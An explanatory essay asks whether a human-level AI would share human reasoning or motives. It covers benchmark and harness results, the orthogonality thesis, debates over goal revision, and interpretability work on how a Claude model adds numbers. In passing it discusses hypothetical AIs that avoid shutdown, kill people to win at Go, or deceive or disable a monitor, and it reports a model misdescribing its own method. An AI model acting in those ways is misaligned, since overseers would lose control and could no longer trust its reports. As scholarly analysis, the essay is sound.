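# Why a human-level AI might not think like humans or care about the physical world

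## What does "human-level" say about an AI, and what does it leave open?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work about as well as a capable person. There is no agreed threshold, and researchers and companies often use a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define in different ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the AI-testing non-profit ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI defines it in terms of economic work (EconoTimes, 2026). Both definitions are about performance, so an examiner can apply them by comparing what the system gets done with what people get done, without knowing how the system did it or why.

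Philosophers and computer scientists have asked since at least the 1980s what else would follow if an AI matched people at most cognitive work. Would it think like people, or want what they want? Would it care about bodies, places and things if it had no body and did all its work through a network?

Knowing that an AI is human-level leaves other questions about it open, as a translation exam illustrates. A woman who passes the exam has shown that she can translate. Her employer will also assume that she gets tired, dislikes pain, is fond of certain people and lives somewhere. These assumptions are probably true, but they rest on her being human, not on her exam result. An AI that passes the same exam has shown that it can translate, but not how it thinks, what it attends to, what it wants (if it wants anything), or which part of the world its wants concern. For example, two systems might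 each want to maximize a number, but one number could be the count of trees in a forest and the other a score in a simulated game.

Definitions of intelligence have the same gap. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, describes a rational agent as one that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. Because the goals are a given, the definition applies equally well to agents with different goals.

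### Performance is not one scale

Even as a claim about performance, "human-level" is rough. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the Italian site noze. Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, and most people could not solve any of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved 13% in a standard run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

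OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, at the time of the GPT-5 Pro runs, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. That access probably doesn't explain GPT-5 Pro's results, because five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. This evidence can't establish whether access explains Astra's results.

Astra did much worse on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal moves, and has to experiment to find out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that humans can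 solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% under what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness.

Astra's 62.7% score compares the number of actions it took on each level with the number people took when they first played that level, so it is not the share of games Astra solved. A full score means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that sets its tools and what it remembers between requests. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't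 read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter when its effort was set to "none".

OpenAI had seen the same mismatch in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers write that the low scores puzzled them because Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. On one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

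Both of Astra's scores have some claim to be the fairer comparison with people. A person playing one of these games keeps a train of thought from move to move, which supports using the adapter. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. Either score measures a model together with its software, so the question "is this model human-level?" is incomplete unless it specifies the software.

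Two of three later models beat Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%.

A model can excel at mathematics and still be far behind a rival at moving objects around. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Astra scored 29.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These scores don't show whether either model is better or worse than people at the task.

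OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to Astra, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, noting that its own games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. The dispute is about how much Astra can do, and settling it would not show what goals, if any, Astra has.

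### The space of possible minds

If human-level performance doesn't determine the rest of an AI's mind, the rest could differ from a human's. Writers on the subject usually illustrate how much by describing a space of all possible ways to build a mind, in which human minds take up a small part.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman gave the picture its name in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman rejected both a single line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from one to the other. He expected a space with many gaps. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain those abilities by differences in design. He distinguished systems by, among other things, whether they are connected to an external environment, move, can model others,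 and have motives about their own motives.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described the space of possible minds as a map. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, and a larger but still tiny circle around it holds all biological life. The rest of the map is minds in general. The map sits within a larger space of optimisation processes, which produce working designs whether or not they think. Natural selection is in that larger space but outside the map, because it produced eyes and wings without having a mind.

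Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates the point by comparing Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who wrote about totalitarianism, with Benny Hill, a British comedian. Their personalities seem very different, but Bostrom thinks this is because people judge such differences by the human range, the only one they know. If the two brains lay side by side, an observer might be unable to tell which was whose, and a microscope would reveal the same types of neuron in the same layers. He concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions, so the comparison doesn't measure how similar the two minds are.

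The attempts to classify minds that Yampolskiy surveys don't share a set of axes, which makes it hard to define or measure "close" and "far" on the map. Ben Goertzel sorts minds mostly by their relation to bodies: one body, several, a changing number, or none in the traditional sense. J. Storrs Hall sorts them by comparison with people. He calls a system "diahuman" if it has human-level capacities in some areas but no general intelligence, and "allohuman" if it is as capable as humans but in different areas. Astra's scores would make it a candidate for either term. Yampolskiy considers Kevin Kelly's taxonomy just a list.

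A more serious problem is that we can't infer which minds engineers will build from the size of the space of possible minds. Nearly all possible strings of letters as long as a novel are gibberish, yet the next novel in the shops will be in a human language, because a person will have written it for other people to read. Similarly, engineers start from designs that already work, the data they have and what customers will pay for, rather than picking minds at random.

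Yampolskiy's proof that the space of possible minds is infinite starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, then copies it and changes the favourite number to N+1, and so on forever. The resulting minds are all distinct, but they could all be human in every other way, so the 
size of the space doesn't show how much minds can differ from ours.

Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. He also names three kinds of information that would help to predict what a particular AI will pursue: what its designers meant it to do, provided they were competent; whether it inherited motives from a human template, as a simulated copy of a brain might; and which intermediate aims would be useful whatever its final goal. An AI's position in the space of possible minds doesn't provide this information. Rosenbloom goes further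 and says that we know very little about that space beyond the natural and artificial examples that now occupy it.

Before computers, every mind that people knew well had evolved, and humans are a narrow sample even of evolved minds. A human trait that seems inseparable from intelligence may therefore only be common in that sample. Showing that an actual AI will lack the trait requires a further argument about how people build such systems.

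### Two opposite errors

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe two habits of thought that have led people to make bad predictions about AI.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting human traits in something that is not human, without a reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of predicting that AIs will resent having worked without pay and take revenge. They reject this prediction, even though it would support their view that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness and fairness in people.

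Mechanomorphism is the habit of expecting an AI to be cold, literal or blind because other machines are. In 1989 an interviewer asked the chess champion Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Ridiculous!" he replied. He said a machine would always remain a machine, and he thought winning required intuition and imagination. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of their match, and Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and lost the next, in 1997. Deep Blue had no feel for a loose pawn structure, but it searched through so many continuations that the structure's long-term effects still influenced its choice.

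Some people believe that any working mind must work like a human one, and this shapes how they imagine an AI that exists only on the internet. They may suppose that it must feel shut in and long for a body, or that it can only move files around and could never understand that there is a world outside.

The inference is faulty in each case, but the conclusion might still be true. If the way an AI is made gives it a human trait, expecting that trait is not a mistake. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is at least the right kind of reason to expect human traits in them.

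### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else the agent wants. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, to use Bostrom's example. People do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about.

Bostrom also imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. To do this, it would need to examine the beach, keep a tally and keep running until it finished, so these would be its instrumental goals. If someone gave it a reliable count, it would have no further use for the beach. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including one as odd as this.

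Observers often can't tell the two kinds of goal apart from behavior. A surveyor who counts sand for a fee and a machine that counts it for its own sake might do the same thing all day, and the difference would appear only when the fee stopped. The word "goal" also doesn't imply a feeling, since Deep Blue played as though it wanted to win but had no passion for chess.

### Four ways of not caring about the physical world

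The claim that a human-level AI wouldn't care about the physical world can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Not representing it | A chess program has data about a board and its pieces, and none about the room where the match takes place. |
| Not attending to it | A system could answer questions about rivers, but it spends all its time on tax law, where rivers never come up. |
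| Not valuing it | A system's only final goal is to calculate more decimal places of pi, so no forest or city matters to it for its own sake. |
| Not using it | A theorem prover works on the computer it has, and takes no step to get more hardware or to change anything outside. |

A system must represent the physical world to value it or plan to use it, but it can represent and use the world without valuing it. The pi calculator might have a detailed and accurate model of power stations, think about them constantly, and use them, all without caring about them for their own sake. Similarly, a person can know a lot about drains and call a plumber without caring about drains for their own sake.

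Evidence for one sense can also be mistaken for evidence of another. Astra's 29.8% on RoboDojo is at most evidence of how well the model represents objects and movements, not of what it values. A model that never mentions its surroundings while writing code may just be attending to the code.

No running AI can avoid using the physical world entirely, because every program that runs draws electricity and warms a room. Yampolskiy also notes that a string of code is not a mind until there is a machine to run it. Here, a system counts as using the physical world when it acts on that world, directly or through people or other machines, as a means to something it wants.

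## Does intelligence bring human motives with it?

Evolution explains why people get hungry, fear injury, care what others think of them, stand by their group and protect their children. Someone who felt no hunger or fear was less likely to live long enough to have children, and someone who felt nothing for their children was less likely to have grandchildren. Humans also depended on groups for food and defence, so it helped to be loyal, to keep a good reputation and to resent people who took without giving. Each of these motives was useful to an animal that had a body, lived among others like it and reproduced. An AI can match people at cognitive work without having evolved in this way.

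Bostrom argues that an AI could be less human in its motives than an alien. The alien would have evolved, so it wouldn't be very surprising if it had motives related to food, air, temperature, disease, predators or offspring. If its species were social, it might resent free riders as people do. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but an AI might value it only as a means to finishing some task.

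Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how easily people assume that other minds share human motives. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that any creature would, without considering what a giant insect might find attractive.

Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He wrote that in 2012, before developers trained models on huge amounts of human writing. This training may make human-like motives easier to produce.

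The evolutionary explanation removes one reason to expect human motives in an AI. An AI could still get them another way, for instance if intelligence alone produced them. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone does not produce human motives.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". According to his orthogonality thesis, almost every point on a graph of intelligence against final goals represents an agent that could exist in principle, including a brilliant one that only wants to count sand.

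Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgment about which ends are worth having. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would book all his painful dental work for Tuesdays and regret it once the pain began. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is the ability the thesis is about.

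Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, or the processing power to let them guide its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost any other goal.

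The agent's environment also matters. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version requires only that they be compatible in some environment.

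*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) uses a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show how the strong version can fail. A more powerful AI captures the maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. The captor will build and maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if the maximiser obeys, but will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across if it refuses. Giving up its goal would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser does so. An intelligent AI wouldn't keep the paperclip goal in that environment, but it might in others, so the weak version still holds.

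*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. For example, a bird learns which berries are poisonous because it eats berries. This is a good reason to expect an evolved mind's abilities and values to fit together, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to have human values. A trained system's abilities also depend on what its training rewards, but developers choose those rewards, and they can train a system that never eats by rewarding correct proofs or high game scores.

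### If Hume was wrong about motivation

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Believing that it will rain leads you to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn any number of facts without gaining a new final goal. His theory would therefore answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, and that these would change what it wanted.

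Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could hold without it.

An agent's desires could be strong enough to override any motive its beliefs gave it. Even if believing that cruelty is wrong always gives an agent some motive to avoid it, an AI that wanted above all to count grains of sand could hold that belief and still act cruelly whenever cruelty helped it count.

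High intelligence may also not require the motivating beliefs. An AI might be excellent at physics, law and planning without believing that cruelty is wrong. This is harder to imagine in a human-level AI, which would have to discuss ethics about as well as a person does. But it could know what people believe about cruelty, and why, without believing it too.

Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory of how beliefs motivate people would then barely apply to it. This supports Bostrom's view only if the engineers could make such a system pursue any goal they chose, and he suggests this is possible without showing how.

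Of the three arguments, Bostrom's appeal to overriding desires assumes the least. People often act against their moral beliefs because they want something else more, so a mind that does this would not be unusual.

### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong tries to show that agents with almost any goal could exist, and that people could build them if they could build AI at all. He asks what motives someone could put into a machine and leaves aside the debate about moral truth.

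AIXI is a mathematical description of an idealized agent that learns about its environment and earns about as much reward as any agent could. The description works for any reward signal, so a theorist can reward the agent for counting sand or curing diseases without changing the rest. However, no computer could run AIXI.

To extend the argument to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines asking a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and a goal, to design an efficient machine that will pursue that goal in our world. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible, even though the designer is not. To deny the thesis for some goal, a critic would have to say that even this designer must fail, and that a human society would fail too if it tried for a million years with huge resources. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

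The argument's starting point is weak, though. AIXI's goal is a separate part by design, and AIXI can't revise it. Someone who believes that general intelligence includes the ability to revise one's goals won't accept that AIXI is generally intelligent.

Armstrong then turns to human-level AI. To avoid worrying about robot bodies, he suggests counting only tasks that someone could do over the internet. He gives several ways to produce such an AI with an unusual goal:

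- Some designs contain an explicit utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome. A programmer could replace one rule with another and leave the planning machinery alone.
- Humans themselves have had an enormous range of goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If one person has had a goal, Armstrong thinks that people who could build AI could build one with a similar goal.
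- People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, including tasks they would never choose for their own sake. An engineer could put the threatened person and the gunman into one system, as a capable component that values its own survival and a simple monitor that punishes it unless it makes progress towards the chosen goal.
- An engineer could combine two agents into one that pursues a compromise between their goals, or build an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another's plans.

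The gunman example is less convincing than the example of swapping a utility function. The threatened component still wants to survive, so it would have a reason to disable or deceive the monitor. Armstrong suggests that it might come to adopt the imposed goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but a machine might not react as people do.

He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People would probably create it through a process such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to produce an AI with every possible goal. He replies that a builder with a particular goal would try hard to preserve it. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone who could build one could connect it to a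 human-level AI with almost any goal, and the pair would pursue that goal with superhuman skill.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build. He says the first ones will come from particular teams, which will use particular methods and probably aim for a narrow range of goals. For designers, the thesis is therefore mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

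### Possible, easy to build and likely

Discussions of orthogonality often conflate three claims about minds without human motives: that they are possible, that they are no harder to build than other minds, and that training is likely to produce them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the first claim and then relying on a stronger one, and argues that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

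Bostrom and Armstrong give good arguments that a mind could be intelligent without having human motives. Most objections depend on disputed theories about morality or goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares get closer to the claim about difficulty in *Orthogonality*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* companion. Their version of the thesis is that, in principle, pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else. They imagine someone who has to make and sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who won't stop just because cubes are boring. The same calculations about how to make cubes could directly control another mind's actions, without that mind needing a separate reason to want cubes.

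This is a good argument that the finished cube maker would need no more planning ability than the cube seller, but it doesn't address whether engineers could find and produce the cube maker as easily. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and that we can't tell which from the thesis.

None of these arguments shows that training is likely to produce an AI without human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods favour complex, strange and unintended preferences, but they treat this as a separate point. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from orthogonality only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare or an aversion to power. So a developer who knows only that a system is intelligent shouldn't expect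 it to want what people want, or to want something as strange as counting sand.

### Moral truths that motivate

If there are moral truths, an AI that is intelligent enough might discover and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance, and not certainty" that humans and AI will agree on moral values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow those values whether or not its designers wanted this.

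In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung argues that superintelligence need not be moral, though he describes the intuition that intelligence and moral reasoning are connected. They do seem to be connected in people, since someone who is better at learning and reasoning should also be better at learning and reasoning about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong, by contrast, lists scientists who did evil or held extreme views, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

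Neither list is much evidence about AI, because all of these scientists were human. Intelligence may make people more moral by helping them act on sympathies they already have, and the lists can't show what it would do for a mind without those sympathies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that their cube maker could get top marks on an ethics exam. It could work out which action was morally best and still take the one that produced the most cubes.

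According to Häggström, the objection works only if there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers call these views moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism, and all three are contested. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it is true but won't rule it out, and he admits it would defeat much of his case for stable goals if it were true. That case assumes a mind can hold on to a goal like making paperclips, which is part of what the moral realist disputes.

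Bostrom argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Such an AI could still design machines or run a company, so it could count as human-level by its performance even if, as a moral realist might answer, it would not be fully rational.

Even if the objection succeeded, it would show only that an AI would have moral motives, which differ from human ones. A moral truth that moved every rational agent wouldn't make an AI hungry, ambitious or fond of its own children, and it might not even favour people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. As Häggström recounts, a superintelligence that acted on that morality would have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most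 efficiently.

Other positions lie between orthogonality and the Tall Order. Häggström credits Armstrong with asking where an AI's goals could end up if it kept revising them. Almost any goal could be a stable end point if orthogonality holds, but there is only one if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be a few, with the AI's starting goals determining which one it reaches.

### Would a general intelligence revise its goals?

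A standard argument for the danger of AI has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They think a general intelligence could also reflect on its goals and revise them, since people do.

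People can reason about ethics and about their own aims, so an AI that matched them across most cognitive work could probably do so too.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win more often by killing everyone. They don't expect it to realize that promises are worth keeping or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can think beyond the game about its power supply should also be able to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

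Häggström replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only standard of value is the number of games it wins, then the claim that some things matter more than Go is false by that standard. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips. It would usually find that keeping its current goal leads to more of them.

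Müller and Cannon anticipated a defence like this. They say it amounts to assuming that no goal is really better than any other, and that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The disagreement is therefore still about whether some standard outside the agent's goals would motivate the agent.

People sometimes revise their goals, but that doesn't settle whether an AI would. People have many motives without a clear ranking, so someone can decide that her ambition is hurting her family and give it up for their sake. An AI with several competing goals might do something similar. Häggström thinks that how often an AI would reflect on its final goals is an open question, and that the answer may depend on how people design the AI.

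Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal. He disputes what he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent won't change its final goal because it judges every action by its current goal, and changing that goal would usually make it harder to achieve. Häggström's paperclip maximiser also illustrates this argument.

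He argues that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. For example, a paperclip maximiser that used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, would have to decide whether the remaining objects still counted as paperclips. The problem remains even with a precise technical definition, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist told to collect phlogiston, a substance that earlier chemists wrongly thought was released by burning, would have to decide what whoever gave the instruction would have wanted.

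Totschnig also thinks that whether an agent accepts a goal depends on its understanding of the world. A general intelligence would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt goals that seemed valid given the values it recognized, rather than whatever goals people gave it.

Totschnig's point about meaning is persuasive, since any agent that learns may have to reinterpret its instructions. His point about validity is weaker, because he assumes that an AI would drop a goal once it saw that nothing justified it. The titanium cube maker could see this and go on making cubes, because its actions don't depend on its conclusions about justification. Totschnig would deny that a general intelligence could work like this, but he doesn't show that building one is impossible.

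Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from a computer scientist's perspective. She agrees that AIs may well change their goals, partly because no agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, so one that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by accident. Many systems don't try to maximize anything. Some choose an action that is good enough when time is short, and others have goals they can complete, such as making enough paperclips.

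She disagrees with Totschnig's claim that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI with the fixed aim of serving humanity could take up and drop many smaller aims, and most people would probably call it autonomous. She also thinks developers might be able to give an AI its values directly, whereas Totschnig expects the AI to find them for itself.

If Totschnig is right, an AI's goals may be unstable, but that doesn't make them human. He thinks a superhuman AI's view of the world could be stranger than any in human history. His argument is a reason to doubt that a machine would count sand forever, and also that it would reliably keep the human goals its designers gave it.

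### Systems that may not want anything

The arguments so far mostly assume that a capable AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks this assumption is also anthropomorphic. He calls it "unconditional anthropomorphism", the belief that any system good enough at solving problems must resemble an animal.

*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces the assumption that intelligence brings human motives with it to people's experience before AI, when every intelligence they knew came from biological evolution. An animal has one body and one point of view, and can only do one sequence of things at a time. Its ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce. AI developers could build systems with some of these features, but solving problems doesn't require all of them.

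Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* illustrates Drexler's alternative with Google Translate. A superintelligent version might know hundreds of languages and translate complicated puns better than any person could, but these abilities wouldn't make it want to do anything besides translate. Drexler thinks engineers could get broad abilities by combining many components like this, each with a narrow task and no need for goals about the world at large.

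Drexler's objection applies to the sand counter as well as to the vengeful robot. The sand counter has no human wants, but it is still an individual that has a lasting purpose and plans everything around that purpose. Drexler points out that the model of a rational agent began as an idealized picture of a human decision-maker. Dennis similarly traces AI researchers' idea of an agent that maximizes utility to economics and game theory, and ultimately to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill.

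The model can still fit AI even though it came from humans. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, also from the *If Anyone Builds It* companion, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that capable AIs will act as though they want things, because acting that way helps them succeed. This reason doesn't depend on AIs resembling people. The best way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to ask which move is most likely to win, and developers are trying to make AIs that succeed in the same way at varied real-world tasks.

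This reply works well for long tasks where things go wrong. A system that has to get a building finished despite late deliveries and bad weather must keep finding new ways to reach the same aim. The reply works poorly for translation, where a system can produce an excellent answer and stop. Even the building system might pursue its aim only while the job lasted. Human-level work includes both kinds of task, so an AI could match people at it without constantly pursuing a single goal.

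## Can a system match human performance without thinking as humans do?

Whether an AI reasons as people do is a separate question from whether it has human motives. Performance tests don't settle how it reasons, because different methods can give the same answers. Suppose two people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order. The other notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, and multiplies 101 by 50. Both get 5,050. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell who had used which method, although the time each person took and any mistakes they made would be clues.

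Developers don't choose how a language model produces its output. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called weights, to improve its output, and any process that produces the right output will do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) cites theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of mathematical functions to any desired accuracy. The theorems don't require the intermediate steps to be recognizable to people, and they don't establish which steps training will find. Training might find humanlike ones, because a hard task may have only a few efficient solutions and language models learn from text in which people explain theirs. So a system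 can match people without thinking as they do, but we need evidence from real systems to know how differently they think.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million components called features, many of which are active only for something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer.

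For 36 + 59, they found two processes running side by side:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. Other features respond to the last digits. They activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
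3. The two results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate can be quite poor. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to pick out 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also traced how it produced the answer in that conversation, and found the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, written by people who used the schoolbook method.

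The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the answer and isn't just active at the same time. Most people would look up the year instead of calculating it this way.

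The method resembles human arithmetic in some ways. Like many people, the model has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers, and it also estimates, as people do. Each step makes sense once someone has pointed it out. The unusual parts are the combination of steps and the model's incorrect account of its own method.

Other results in the same study look more human. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and features for Texas were active as an intermediate step. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". In a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with that word. The researchers found such features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

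These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of the model's thinking resembles ours.

### Errors that people do not make

A system's mistakes can reveal how it works without anyone examining its internals. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make image-recognition programs mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly, in a pattern calculated to cause the error. A person would see the same photograph, but the program would give the wrong label with high confidence. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, showed that a program could label ordinary photographs well while relying on patterns that people ignore or can't see.

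Later experiments made the difference look less absolute. Researchers showed people adversarial images, including some that looked like noise, and asked them to guess what label a machine had given each one. People did better than chance. They could apparently see some of what misled the machine, but the images didn't necessarily fool them, since guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it.

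The cause of these errors is also disputed. If these programs fail because they work differently from brains, the errors might remain as the programs improve. Another view is that the programs fail because they are much smaller than brains and haven't learned to filter out noise as early human vision does. In that case, larger or better-trained programs should make fewer of these errors. The original examples also come from image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how a current language model reasons through a legal problem.

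### Distinctions with no human concept

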